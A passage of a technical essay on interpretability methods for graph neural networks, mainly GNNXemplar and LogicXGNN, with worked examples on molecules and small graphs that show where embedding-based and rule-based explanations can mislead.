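GNNXemplar explains node classification, in which a graph neural network labels the nodes of one large graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Armgaan and colleagues argue that searching for motifs (recurring subgraphs) doesn't suit this task. The classical definition of a motif relies on graph isomorphism and "handles only discrete node labels", and exact repeats are so rare that the notion becomes ambiguous. They therefore propose using an "approximate space" where "structurally and semantically similar patterns can be meaningfully observed", and they look for dense regions of the graph neural network's embedding space.

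This is a good argument against exact matching on such data, but it doesn't show that nodes with nearby embeddings are similar in structure or meaning. That depends on what the network has learned.

The method borrows from exemplar theory, a psychological theory in which people categorise new things by comparing them with remembered examples. To find good examples, GNNXemplar lists each training node's $k$ nearest neighbours in embedding space, counting only nodes with the same predicted class. The experiments use $k = 5$. It then reverses the lists. The reverse nearest-neighbour set of node $v$ contains every node that has $v$ on its list:

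$$R(v) = \{\,u : v \in \mathrm{NN}_k(u) \ \text{and} \ \Phi(u) = \Phi(v)\,\}$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's prediction. Suppose three nodes have embeddings at 0, 1 and 1.9 on a line, and $k = 1$. The middle node is the nearest neighbour of both others, so its reverse set contains both. The node at 0 is nobody's nearest neighbour, so its reverse set is empty. The middle node is therefore the better exemplar. As in GLGExplainer, there is no fixed distance limit, and an isolated node still has five nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

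GNNXemplar picks exemplars greedily, starting with the node that has the largest reverse set and then repeatedly adding the node whose set covers the most uncovered nodes. If three candidates cover nodes {1, 2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}, it picks the first and then the third, because the second adds nothing new. It stops once the exemplars cover 95% of the training nodes. Finding the best possible set of a given size is NP-hard, but the greedy choice always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

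A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes a rule for each exemplar. It works from 50 nodes in the exemplar's reverse set and 50 outside it, some of which a program holds back for validation. Each node comes with a summary of its attributes, the classes that the network predicts for nodes at each distance from it, and how much the attributes of those nodes differ from the exemplar's. The rule is a short Python function that should return true for nodes in the reverse set and false for the others. The program tests the function and reports its errors, and the model revises the function until it reaches 95% accuracy on the validation nodes or five rounds have passed.

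The language model also translates the function into plain English for the user. In TAGCora, a citation network, a paper belongs to "Rule Learning" if its text mentions terms such as "inductive logic programming" or if most nearby papers belong to that class. The full rule for a class joins its exemplars' functions with OR. To classify a new node, the program runs these functions instead of measuring the node's distance to any exemplar, so the match depends on written conditions, although the embeddings determine which nodes the language model learns from.

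### Testing the case for an approximate space

Armgaan and colleagues compared GNNXemplar with GLGExplainer, GNNInterpreter, and GCNeuron. GNNInterpreter generates typical graphs for each class, and GCNeuron finds concepts that activate individual neurons. The table gives each method's fidelity on test nodes.

| Dataset | GNNXemplar | GNNInterpreter | GCNeuron | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
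| TAGCora | 0.83 | not applicable | 0.51 | no formula |
| Citeseer | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no formula |
| WikiCS | 0.78 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.84 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.82 | not applicable | 0.56 | no formula |
| Questions | 0.92 | not applicable | out of memory | out of memory |
| Minesweeper | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
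| BA-Shapes | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

GNNXemplar has the highest score on every dataset, but its competitors were designed to explain networks that classify whole graphs. To adapt them, the researchers cut out each node's neighbourhood and treated it as a separate graph with the node's label. GNNInterpreter's "not applicable" entries support the argument against exact matching, because its patterns can be applied only through subgraph isomorphism, which fails on continuous features. The other failures are weaker evidence about matching, since GLGExplainer groups subgraphs by learned embeddings and still has the lowest scores in the table.

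Precision and recall distinguish false matches from missed ones. Precision is the share of accepted nodes that the network puts in the class, and recall is the share of the class's nodes that the rule accepts. On Citeseer and Minesweeper, GNNInterpreter had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. A rule that accepts every node would have the same scores if half the nodes belonged to the class, so a fidelity of 0.50 on these datasets is no better than chance. On WikiCS, GNNXemplar had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.58. Its rules made few false matches but missed 42% of the nodes they should have accepted, so moving to an approximate space didn't eliminate missed matches.

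In ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, the researchers tested other parts of GNNXemplar. Fidelity fell when they chose exemplars at random or made the language model write each rule in a single attempt. They also varied the number of neighbours, the sample sizes and the type of network. On WikiCS, fidelity was 0.72 with one neighbour, 0.78 with five and 0.69 with 100. On TAGCora, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 across three types of network.

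None of these experiments changed only the matching rule, so the high fidelity could come mainly from the language model's flexible rules. A direct test would keep the language model, the node summaries and the number of exemplars the same, but group the nodes by their raw attributes or by a structural hash instead of by their embeddings.

It could also come from the node summaries, which include the network's predictions for neighbouring nodes. The first function for "Rule Learning" gives a paper 0.5 points for certain keywords, 0.3 if the network puts more than 80% of the paper's direct neighbours in the class, and 0.2 if it does the same for nodes two steps away. A paper needs 0.5 points, so its neighbours' predicted classes can be enough on their own. In BA-Shapes, where nodes have no features, the rule for every class refers to the classes of neighbours.

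Such a rule explains one prediction by other predictions and does not identify what in the input led to them. It may also agree with the network simply because linked papers tend to get the same label. The comparison has no baseline that assigns each node the most common predicted class among its neighbours, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Rules that use predicted labels can still reveal the model's mistakes. In Questions, a graph of users on a question-and-answer site, inactive users mostly connect to active ones. GNNXemplar's rule for inactive users, however, required at least half of their neighbours to be inactive. When the researchers looked at examples, they found that the graph neural network had mislabelled active neighbours as inactive.

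The researchers also asked 60 people with a background in computer science or engineering to compare text explanations with drawings of subgraphs, in five questions each. They removed feature information from the text to make the comparison fairer. Participants preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. The study did not test whether participants could use an explanation to predict what the network would do.

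### Why close embeddings can mislead

Lu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to trust embeddings in networks where no update step gives different inputs the same result, such as GIN, which adds up neighbours' vectors. They prove that if the possible input features are countable, two nodes in such a network have equal embeddings exactly when their computation trees are identical. They also assume that similar embeddings come from similar subgraphs, but the theorem covers only equality. Different trees can have embeddings that are very close or far apart, depending on the weights.

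Networks that average neighbours' vectors can give different trees the same embedding. In the example network, a carbon with one carbon neighbour and one oxygen neighbour, as in ethanol, has the same embedding as a carbon with two of each, as in the solvent 2,2-dimethoxypropane. Lu and colleagues warn of "a higher risk of clustering multiple entirely different substructures to the same concept" in such networks. To address this, they add a structural code, such as one from the WL test, to each embedding. Grouping the two carbons may still describe the network accurately, since its final layer can't distinguish them either. But a chemist who sees only one of the two structures would misunderstand what the concept includes.

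Distance can also reflect differences that don't affect the classifier's score. In the example network, nitromethane and nitrosomethane have graph embeddings 0.21 apart but the same score, because their differences cancel in the final layer. A change of the same size in the nitrogen entry alone would shift the score by about 0.85, enough to take nitrobenzene from 0.42 to −0.43 and reverse its classification. The two changes are equally large when measured by ordinary distance, which both k-means and GNNXemplar use.

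Over-smoothing makes whether two atoms count as "close" depend on the number of layers. Suppose each round replaces an atom's vector with the average of its own vector and its neighbours'. In nitromethane, the carbon and the oxygens each have the nitrogen as their only neighbour, so the distance between carbon and oxygen halves every round, from 1.41 to 0.71 after one round and 0.04 after five, as all the atoms' vectors approach (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). A cutoff of 0.1 would separate carbon from oxygen after one round but group them together after five. The classifier might still distinguish them, because large weights can amplify a small difference.

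Clustering can discard differences that the embeddings preserve and the network uses. BA-Community is a synthetic graph made by attaching small house shapes to a large random graph, and the network is trained to identify each node's position in a house. Magister and colleagues found a cluster that mixed the top and bottom nodes of houses. A decision tree given only each node's cluster predicted the right label 68% of the time, while the network's final layer, using the same embeddings, was right more than 95% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the random graph, which dominated the clusters. The network had six layers, so over-smoothing may have contributed, but they didn't test this.

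Which nodes match depends on the clustering algorithm as well as the network's embeddings. On BA-Shapes, k-means grouped nodes that had the same position in different houses, while two other algorithms, applied to the same network's embeddings, grouped neighbouring nodes from a single house.

Researchers define purity, a measure of how mixed a cluster is, in different ways. Magister and colleagues use graph edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one displayed neighbourhood into another, so a score of zero is best. Azzolin and colleagues label each piece by the shape or group it contains and report the share of a cluster that has the most common label, so a score of one is best.

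| Method | Dataset | Measure | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCExplainer | BA-Grid | edit distance | 0.00 |
| GCExplainer | BA-Shapes | edit distance | 3.38 |
| GCExplainer | REDDIT-BINARY | edit distance | 5.40 |
| GCExplainer | Mutagenicity | edit distance | 6.97 |
| GLGExplainer | BAMultiShapes | most common label | 0.87 |
| GLGExplainer | Hospital contacts | most common label | 0.78 |
| GLGExplainer | Mutagenicity | most common label | 1.00 |

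Both measures can make clusters look more uniform than they are. The edit distances compare only the three neighbourhoods nearest each cluster's centre, and only if they have at most 15 nodes, so they leave out neighbourhoods farther from the centre. They also depend on how much of each neighbourhood the user displays. With five clusters on BA-Shapes, the average distance was 8.4 for neighbourhoods of one step, 1.0 for two steps and 6.0 for three, although the clusters hadn't changed.

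GLGExplainer's perfect score on Mutagenicity has a different weakness. Any piece that doesn't match a known toxic group is labeled "Others", so a cluster of unrelated pieces counts as pure if they all have that label. This may explain why, despite the perfect score, Armgaan and colleagues found in their GraphTrail paper that the clusters were too varied for one example to represent.

Fidelity doesn't reliably reveal mixed clusters either. When Azzolin and colleagues used two prototypes on BAMultiShapes, purity on the validation set was 0.42, but fidelity was 0.93. With six prototypes, purity doubled to 0.84, while fidelity rose only to 0.95. A formula can closely match the network's predictions even when the subgraphs that count as the same concept have little structure in common.

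## How LogicXGNN combines exact topology with learned features

Every LogicXGNN predicate uses both exact and learned matching. The connections around a node must match exactly, while the node features only need to fall into the right learned group. Geng and colleagues first build the predicates from the network's embeddings, then translate them into conditions on the original features, such as atom types, so that a person can check them without running the network.

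### Building the predicates

The method describes each node $v$ in the training graphs in two parts. The first is the topology of its receptive field:

$$\text{Pattern}_{\text{struct}}(v) = \text{Hash}(\text{ReceptiveField}(v, A, L))$$

Here $A$ lists the edges and $L$ is the number of layers. The hash is a WL hash computed without node features. Geng and colleagues record the topology separately because over-smoothing can make structural differences hard to recover from the embeddings.

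The second part summarises the node's embedding. Only a few entries of an embedding usually matter for the class, so the method looks for those first. It fits a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that each compare one number with a threshold, to the embeddings of whole graphs:

$$\text{DecisionTree}(\{h_G\}, \hat{Y}) \rightarrow (K, T)$$

$\hat{Y}$ contains the network's predictions, $K$ is the set of entries that the tree uses, and $T$ contains their thresholds. In the experiments, the entries came from a tree with an accuracy of at least 95%.

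These thresholds apply to graphs, but the method needs a description of each node. Since a graph's embedding is the average of its nodes' embeddings, Geng and colleagues reuse the same thresholds for the nodes:

$$I_k(h_v) = 1 \text{ if } h_v[k] \geq T_k, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The resulting list of ones and zeros is the node's embedding pattern. If the tree uses three entries, a node might have the pattern (1, 0, 1). The node's full description is the pair

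$$f(v) = (\text{Pattern}_{\text{struct}}(v), \text{Pattern}_{\text{emb}}(v))$$

and every distinct pair in the training graphs becomes a predicate. A predicate is true for a graph if at least one of the graph's nodes has that pair.

*Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, fitted the decision tree to the true labels. This favours entries that separate the true classes, even where the network does not distinguish them. The ICLR version fits the tree to the network's predictions instead.

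### Five graphs and one threshold

Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with five small graphs and a one-layer network. Each node has two features, its degree and a type, A or B. The graphs are:

- G1: a centre with three neighbours
- G2: a centre with four neighbours
- G3: two connected nodes, each with two more neighbours
- G4: a triangle with one extra node attached to a corner
- G5: a triangle with two extra nodes attached to the same corner

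The network computes two numbers per node. The decision tree uses only the second, with a threshold of 0.18.

| Graph | Second number for each node | Average | Nodes at 0.18 or above | Network's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| G2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0 |
| G3 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.117 | 1 | 0 |
| G4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.48, 0.5 | 0.295 | 2 | 1 |
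| G5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.46, 0.5 | 0.272 | 3 | 1 |

Combining each node's topology with its single bit gives six predicates.

| Predicate | Neighbours of the node | Bit | Graphs where it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | one | 0 | all five |
| p2 | one | 1 | G1, G3, G5 |
| p3 | two | 1 | G4, G5 |
| p4 | three | 0 | G1, G3, G4 |
| p5 | four | 1 | G2 |
| p6 | four | 0 | G5 |

The example doesn't quite follow the paper's definition of a receptive field, which includes edges between neighbours. The four-neighbour nodes in G2 and G5 have the same hash, even though two of the node's neighbours are connected in G5 and none are in G2, so the example must leave those edges out. Including them would give seven predicates instead of six. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose one reading, and the choice affects which nodes match.

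### From predicates to class rules

For each training graph, the method records which predicates are true. G1's record is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). A second decision tree learns to predict the class from these records. In the example, the tree uses only p3, assigning a graph to class 1 if p3 is true and to class 0 otherwise.

On real data the trees contain more tests, and each path through a tree becomes a clause. With two tests per path, the rule for "mutagenic" on Mutagenicity was (NOT p2 AND p20) OR (p2 AND NOT p38). The numbering is specific to each dataset, so this p2 is not the p2 of the example. Every graph follows exactly one path, so exactly one class rule is true for it.

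The tree also classifies graphs that contain none of its patterns. On IMDB, a dataset of networks of actors who appeared together in films, one clause of the class 0 rule consists of ten negated predicates. If every neighbourhood in a new graph has a topology that never occurred in training, the rule puts the graph in class 0, whatever the network predicts. Such graphs are more likely where large neighbourhoods rarely repeat. On BAMultiShapes, the rules refer to a predicate numbered 4495, but the training graphs have only about 32,000 nodes, an average of at most about seven per predicate.

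Some predicates in the rules have no effect. BBBP is a dataset that records whether each of 2,050 molecules can cross the blood-brain barrier. One of the class 0 rules for BBBP includes both (NOT p38 AND p5 AND NOT p59) and (NOT p38 AND p5 AND p59) as alternatives, so whether p59 is true makes no difference. A reader who doesn't simplify the formula could conclude that the network uses the pattern p59 represents.

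The records also leave out every training graph that the network misclassified, so the second tree is trained without examples of the network's mistakes.

### Turning hashes and bits into readable conditions

At this stage, a predicate is still a hash and a list of bits. The topology is easy to draw, but a reader can't interpret the bits, so the method looks for feature conditions that predict them. It needs to list the features of a neighbourhood in a consistent order, because a condition such as "the third node is oxygen" is useful only if "third" always refers to the same position.

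Geng and colleagues group nodes into orbits. Two nodes are in the same orbit if some rearrangement of the graph puts one in the other's place and keeps all the connections the same:

$$\text{Orb}(v) = \{u \in V \mid \exists\, \pi \in \text{Aut}(G) \text{ such that } \pi(v) = u\}$$

$\text{Aut}(G)$ is the set of all rearrangements of a graph's nodes that preserve its edges, ignoring node features. For example, the subgraph within one step of the nitrogen in nitrobenzene contains the nitrogen and its three neighbors, two oxygens and a carbon. The neighbors' positions in this subgraph are interchangeable, so they form one orbit, and the nitrogen forms another.

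The feature vector $Z$ joins the features of each orbit in turn:

$$Z_G = \text{CONCAT}_{\text{Orb} \in O(G)}\big(\text{AGGREGATE}_{u \in \text{Orb}}\, X_u\big)$$

$O(G)$ is the ordered list of orbits, and $X_u$ contains the features of node $u$. An orbit with one node keeps that node's features. For a larger orbit, the method counts discrete features and averages continuous ones. The nitrogen's vector is therefore (nitrogen; one carbon, two oxygens).

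When several predicates have the same topology but different bits, another decision tree learns to distinguish them using $Z$. Its conditions are the grounding rules. In the five-graph example, p1 and p2 both describe nodes with one neighbour. The $Z$ of the first node in G1 is (1, A, 3, B), which gives its own degree and type followed by its neighbour's. The node's own type is enough to distinguish the two predicates, so the tree assigns type A to p1 and type B to p2.

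No other predicate has the same topology as p3, so grounding p3 doesn't require a tree. Geng and colleagues translate p3 as "the node has degree 2", so the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if it has a node of degree 2.

This translation drops the embedding bit. Suppose a new graph is a chain of three nodes and the network gives each of them 0.1. The average is below 0.18, so the first decision tree would put the graph in class 0. The middle node's bit is 0, so p3 is false. But the middle node has degree 2, so the translated rule predicts class 1. This error doesn't show up in the training graphs because every node of degree 2 in them is part of a triangle and has a value above 0.18. In the earlier version, Geng and colleagues also derived the rule "class 1 if the graph has a cycle" from the same five graphs, and that rule would classify the chain correctly.

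### A predicate from the blood-brain barrier data

The grounding rule for p36 in BBBP is more typical. Geng and colleagues draw its topology with a red central node, a blue node and four teal edges that are interchangeable by symmetry. The predicate is true in either of two cases:

- The blue node is an oxygen, and at least one teal edge connects a carbon to an oxygen.
- The blue node is not an oxygen, at least two teal edges connect a carbon to an oxygen, and none connects a carbon to a nitrogen.

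The table applies this rule to four invented combinations, all with the required topology.

| Blue node | Teal carbon–oxygen edges | Teal carbon–nitrogen edges | p36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 1 | 1 | true |
| Carbon | 2 | 0 | true |
| Carbon | 2 | 1 | false |
| Carbon | 1 | 0 | false |

The user also sees the five most common subgraphs that satisfy p36, each with the share of p36 molecules that contain it. These subgraphs show more of the variation within a predicate than the single example GLGExplainer displays for each cluster.

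The rule for p36 counts edges, although the definition of $Z$ includes only node features. Edge counts can matter when node counts are equal. Without hydrogens, 2-methoxyethylamine is the chain C–O–C–C–N and O-propylhydroxylamine is the chain N–O–C–C–C. Seen from the middle carbon, both have one oxygen and one carbon at the first step and one carbon and one nitrogen at the second, so their node-based $Z$ vectors are equal. A two-layer network can distinguish them because the oxygen is next to the outer carbon in the first molecule and next to the nitrogen in the second. A rule that counts carbon–oxygen edges can reproduce that difference, which no rule over node counts can do.

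Grounding rules also work with continuous features, for which exact matching is impractical. Geng and colleagues tested this by replacing the atom types in part of Mutagenicity with random numbers. In one case of the resulting rule for a predicate, one feature of the central orbit had to exceed 0.94, a different feature in a second orbit had to exceed 0.04, and another in a third orbit had to be at most 0.14. This shows that the format can handle continuous values, but because the features were random, it doesn't show that the thresholds have any chemical meaning.

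### Three tests for the same predicate

The paper describes three ways to decide whether a predicate is true for a new graph.

| Test | Topology | Features | Runs the network on the new graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding pattern (Section 3.1) | same hash | the node's embedding has the same bits | yes |
| Matching subgraph (Appendix B.2, condition 1) | exact copy | presumably the same as in the stored subgraph | no |
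| Grounding rule (Appendix B.2, condition 2) | same structural pattern | any features that satisfy the rule | no |

In the appendix, Geng and colleagues write that a predicate is true under either of the two conditions, and that they adopt condition 2. However, the main text refers to the definition based on the embedding pattern when describing how the rules make predictions. The appendix is more explicit, so condition 2 more likely describes what they did.

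Condition 2 relaxes the features and keeps the topology exact. The embeddings have no direct role in it. They supplied the bits that the grounding rule learned to imitate, and after that the rule looks only at the original features. (The earlier version was different: its $Z$ included the neighbours' predicates, so applying a rule still required their embeddings.)

Suppose the grounding rule for a nitro group in a one-layer network is "three neighbours, and the centre is nitrogen". The rule also matches the nitrogen in trimethylamine, which has three carbon neighbours, because the rule doesn't specify which atoms the neighbours are. But no rule for the three-neighbour topology can match the nitrogen in nitrosobenzene, which has only two neighbours, even though the example network from the first section puts nitrobenzene and nitrosobenzene in the same class. LogicXGNN can cover nitrosobenzene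 only with a separate predicate, and only if the training graphs contain a node with the two-neighbour topology.

The grounding rule's result can also differ from that of the embedding pattern it approximates. Three selected entries allow eight possible bit patterns. If nodes with a certain topology had only two of those patterns in training, the tree assigns every new node with that topology to one of the two. If the network gives a new node a third pattern, that node matches neither predicate under the embedding test but still matches one of them under condition 2.

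### Averages, single nodes and lost counts

A threshold that separates graph averages may not be meaningful for a single node. One node in G1 has a value of 0.2 and therefore gets a bit of 1, although G1's average is 0.125, well below the threshold of 0.18. Every graph in the example, including the three in class 0, has at least one node above the threshold, so the bit can't separate the classes by itself. The topology alone separates them, because only G4 and G5 have nodes of degree 2.

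Turning values into bits and then asking only whether a match exists discards two more kinds of information: how far a value is above the threshold and how many nodes are above it. The averages depend on both. Suppose a network gives these values to the nodes of three ten-node rings:

| Ring | Node values | Average | Compared with 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | one at 0.5, nine at 0.1 | 0.14 | below |
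| Second | one at 1.5, nine at 0.1 | 0.24 | above |
| Third | six at 0.5, four at 0.1 | 0.34 | above |

All nodes in a ring have the same topology, so each ring contains the same two predicates, one with a bit of 1 and one with a bit of 0. Any rule over those predicates gives all three rings the same class. If the network separates them at 0.18, the rule is wrong about at least one, however good the grounding is. Recording the share of nodes that match each predicate would distinguish the first ring from the third but not from the second.

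### When the order of the orbits depends on the file

Grounding rules refer to positions in $Z$, so they work only if the same neighbourhood always produces the same order. The method puts the central node's orbit first and sorts the others by size, then by their nodes' degrees, then by distance from the centre. If two orbits are still tied, it uses the nodes' identifiers, which usually just follow the order in which a file lists the nodes.

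Geng and colleagues write that the order "can be reliably reproduced across isomorphic subgraphs" (subgraphs with the same topology). Their Theorem D.1 proves only that the order is fully determined for one graph with a fixed structure and centre. The proof relies on identifiers being unique within a graph, but two copies of a graph can have different identifiers. A remark after the theorem does limit the result to repeated runs on "the same graph instance".

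In 2-methoxypentane, for example, the central carbon has three arms: a single carbon, an oxygen followed by a carbon, and a chain of three carbons. With hydrogens left out, a three-layer network's receptive field for the central carbon covers the whole molecule. The arms have different lengths, so no two atoms are interchangeable and each atom is its own orbit. But the oxygen and the first carbon of the longest arm both have degree 2 and are one step from the centre, so degree and distance don't distinguish them.

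SMILES notation can represent this molecule as `CC(OC)CCC` or as `CC(CCC)OC`, with one of the arms in brackets. If the identifiers follow the order of the letters, the tie is broken differently for each string.

| SMILES | Oxygen's number | Tied carbon's number | Fifth position in $Z$ | Sixth position in $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CC(OC)CCC` | 3 | 5 | oxygen | carbon |
| `CC(CCC)OC` | 6 | 3 | carbon | oxygen |

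The grounding rule "the fifth position is oxygen" is true for the first version and false for the second. The network gives the central carbon the same embedding in both, because message passing doesn't depend on numbering. Writing every molecule in a standard form would fix this case, but the same neighbourhood could still be numbered differently inside two larger molecules. A better tie-breaker would use the structure itself, such as the degrees of each atom's neighbours. That would settle the tie here, because the oxygen's neighbours have degrees 1 and 3, while the carbon's have degrees 2 and 3.

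A related problem is that the algorithm in the paper searches for all symmetries of a neighbourhood, including those that move its central node. In G1, a central node of type A is attached to a node of type B with degree 3. In G3, the two types are swapped. Each neighbourhood is a single edge, whose two ends are interchangeable. If the two ends shared an orbit, both neighbourhoods would give the same $Z$, with one A, one B and an average degree of 2, although the central node in G1 belongs to p1 and the one in G3 belongs to p2. Geng and colleagues avoid this in their example by treating the central node as an orbit of its own.

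That solution isn't enough when the hash doesn't record which node is central. As with propane earlier, the oxygen and either carbon in dimethyl ether (C–O–C) have the same hash in a two-layer network. The oxygen's $Z$ has two parts, one for itself and one for the pair of carbons, while each carbon's $Z$ has three, for itself, the other carbon and the oxygen. One decision tree would have to compare vectors of different lengths whose second parts refer to different positions. Marking the central node before computing the hash would give the oxygen and the carbons different hashes.

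## Which subgraphs are functionally equivalent, and in what sense

Geng and colleagues write that condition 2, LogicXGNN's test of exact topology plus a grounding rule, finds "functionally equivalent subgraphs", but they don't define the term. It could mean that no network of the same type could distinguish the subgraphs, or only that the network being explained assigns them the same class. It could also mean that chemists consider them alike, which doesn't depend on the network.

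### Five meanings of "equivalent"

The table lists five definitions, starting with the one that demands the most of the network.

| Equivalence | What must be the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural | the central nodes' embeddings, for every choice of weights | a hub joined to a six-node ring and a hub joined to two triangles |
| Embedding | the central nodes' embeddings in this trained network | a carbon bonded to chlorine and one bonded to bromine, if training gave both elements the same weights |
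| State | which of the selected embedding entries reach their thresholds | the nitrogens in nitro and amine groups, with a threshold of 0.9 on the nitrogen entry |
| Output | the network's output after one subgraph replaces the other | nitro and nitroso groups attached to a single carbon |
| Real-world | the effect that the network is meant to predict | two groups that both make a molecule mutagenic |

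Architectural equivalence implies embedding equivalence, which implies state equivalence because equal numbers fall on the same side of any threshold. Neither implication holds in reverse. The nitro and amine nitrogens have the same state but different embeddings. Chlorine and bromine have the same embedding, but retraining could give them different weights.

Output equivalence doesn't follow from the other definitions when the network classifies whole graphs. Suppose every node starts with the value 1, and a one-layer network adds the neighbours' values to the node's own. A hub with six neighbours gets 7 whether or not its neighbours are connected to each other. But each neighbour gets 4 if the six form a ring and 2 if they are unconnected, so the average node values are 4.4 and 2.7. A classifier with a cutoff of 3 on the average would put the two graphs in different classes, although the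 hubs are architecturally equivalent. This problem doesn't arise in node classification, because the final layer uses only the node's own embedding.

Whether two subgraphs are equivalent in output also depends on the rest of the graph. The table gives the example network's probability of "mutagenic" when a nitro or nitroso group is attached to each of three carbon skeletons. One of these, naphthalene, consists of two fused six-carbon rings.

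| Skeleton | With nitro | With nitroso | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 0.91 | 0.91 | probability and class |
| Benzene | 0.60 | 0.55 | class |
| Naphthalene | 0.51 | 0.46 | neither |

Anyone claiming that two groups are interchangeable therefore has to specify which molecules the claim covers and whether the probability or only the class must stay the same. Even when the output is identical, the internal state can differ. On methane, the nitrogen's oxygen entry is 0.33 in the nitro group and 0.25 in the nitroso group, so a threshold of 0.3 separates the two groups.

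Real-world equivalence neither implies nor follows from any of the others, since a network can be wrong about chemistry.

### What a standard network cannot see

Equal computation trees guarantee architectural equivalence. In 2019, Keyulu Xu et al. and Christopher Morris et al. independently showed that a standard GNN can separate two nodes only if the WL procedure, starting from the node features, also separates them. Geerts, Mazowiecki and Pérez (2020) prove a slightly more general version round by round in *Let's Agree to Degree*.

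If two nodes have the same WL label after some round, they also had the same label one round earlier, and their neighbours can be paired so that the two nodes in each pair had the same label. If equal labels meant equal vectors in that earlier round, the paired neighbours send equal messages, the messages have equal sums, and the two nodes update to equal vectors. Equal labels mean equal features at the start, so the argument applies to every round. It holds for any weights, so training cannot separate the nodes.

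Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, express the same limit as an invariance. Unravelling a graph from a node means replacing it with that node's computation tree, treated as a graph in its own right. They show that an $L$-layer network gives the node the same output in the original graph and in the tree:

$$\mathcal{N}(G, v) = \mathcal{N}(\text{Unr}^K(G, v)) \quad \text{for every } K \geq L$$

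Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, and $\text{Unr}^K(G, v)$ is the $K$-layer computation tree of node $v$ in graph $G$. For the corner of a triangle, the two-layer tree has seven nodes: the corner, its two neighbours and two neighbours for each of those. A two-layer network gives the same output for the triangle's corner as for the root of this tree, which has no cycles.

Some rule languages have the same limit. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) discusses one of them, graded modal logic, which can express conditions such as "this node is a nitrogen and at least two of its neighbours are oxygens". Whether such a formula is true at a node depends only on the node's unravelled tree, so it can't distinguish two nodes if a network of the same depth can't. Graded modal logic therefore can't express "this node is in a triangle", a condition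 that LogicXGNN's hashes can capture.

Equal trees are sufficient but not always necessary for architectural equivalence in standard networks. The carbons in ethanol and 2,2-dimethoxypropane from an earlier example have different trees, yet every one-layer network that averages neighbours gives them equal embeddings.

### Extra information about degrees

The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2017, is an exception to the guarantee. It scales each message by the degrees of both nodes:

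$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{1+d_v}\,W h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+d_v)(1+d_u)}}\,W h_u\Big)$$

where $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of node $v$. Geerts and colleagues show that WL still limits what a GCN can separate, but that the GCN may be one round ahead, because it uses degrees from the start while WL needs a round to work them out.

For example, an end carbon in ethane (two carbons) and one in propane (three in a row) each have one carbon neighbour, so their one-layer trees are equal. But that neighbour has degree 1 in ethane and 2 in propane. If every carbon starts at 1 and $W$ is 1, one round of the GCN gives the end carbon 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in ethane and 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91 in propane. The result therefore depends on an atom two steps away after only one round.

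A plain GCN can also give equal embeddings to nodes that WL separates, because it applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours. In methanol, for example, the carbon and the oxygen both get the average of their two starting vectors. Geerts and colleagues prove that a learnable parameter balancing a node's own features against its neighbours' removes this weakness.

This matters for LogicXGNN because Geng and colleagues use GCNs by default. The end carbons of ethane and propane have the same one-step topology and atom types, so any grounding rule based on these treats them the same, but a threshold of 0.95 would give them different bits. Geng and colleagues describe the GCN's aggregation as an average, which would avoid the problem. If their software uses Kipf and Welling's scaling instead, the network uses the neighbours' degrees, which the one-step neighbourhood leaves out unless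 the node features include them.

### A ring and two triangles

LogicXGNN can also separate nodes that the network treats as identical. Suppose one graph is a ring of six nodes, another is two disconnected triangles, and every node starts with the value 1. The table applies the example network's update, which adds half the neighbours' average to a node's own value.

| | Six-node ring | Two triangles |
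|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of each node | 2 | 2 |
| Each node's value after one round | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each node's value after two rounds | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Graph average after two rounds | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Subgraph within one step of a node | three nodes in a row | a triangle |
| Starting labels for that subgraph's hash | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

The values stay equal for any weights and any number of layers, because every node has two neighbours identical to itself. Degree scaling doesn't change this, since all the degrees are 2. The hashes differ because LogicXGNN extracts each neighbourhood before hashing it. In the ring, this removes an edge from each of the node's neighbours, which lowers their degrees to 1. In the triangle, the neighbours are connected to each other and keep their degree of 2.

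The two graphs therefore have different predicates, and a rule could assign them to different classes. The network always assigns them to the same class, so such a rule would mispredict the network's output for at least one of them.

Real molecules can have the same problem. Ethylene oxide is a ring of one oxygen and two carbons, and 1,4-dioxane is a six-membered ring that contains the sequence oxygen, carbon, carbon twice. In both molecules, each oxygen has two carbon neighbours, and each carbon has one carbon and one oxygen neighbour. Their computation trees are therefore equal at every depth, with or without the hydrogens. A standard network with mean pooling must give both molecules the same output unless the atom features contain extra information, such as ring size. LogicXGNN gives their oxygens different hashes in a one-layer network, because the oxygen's two neighbours are bonded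 to each other only in ethylene oxide.

### Two claims about the same kind of hash

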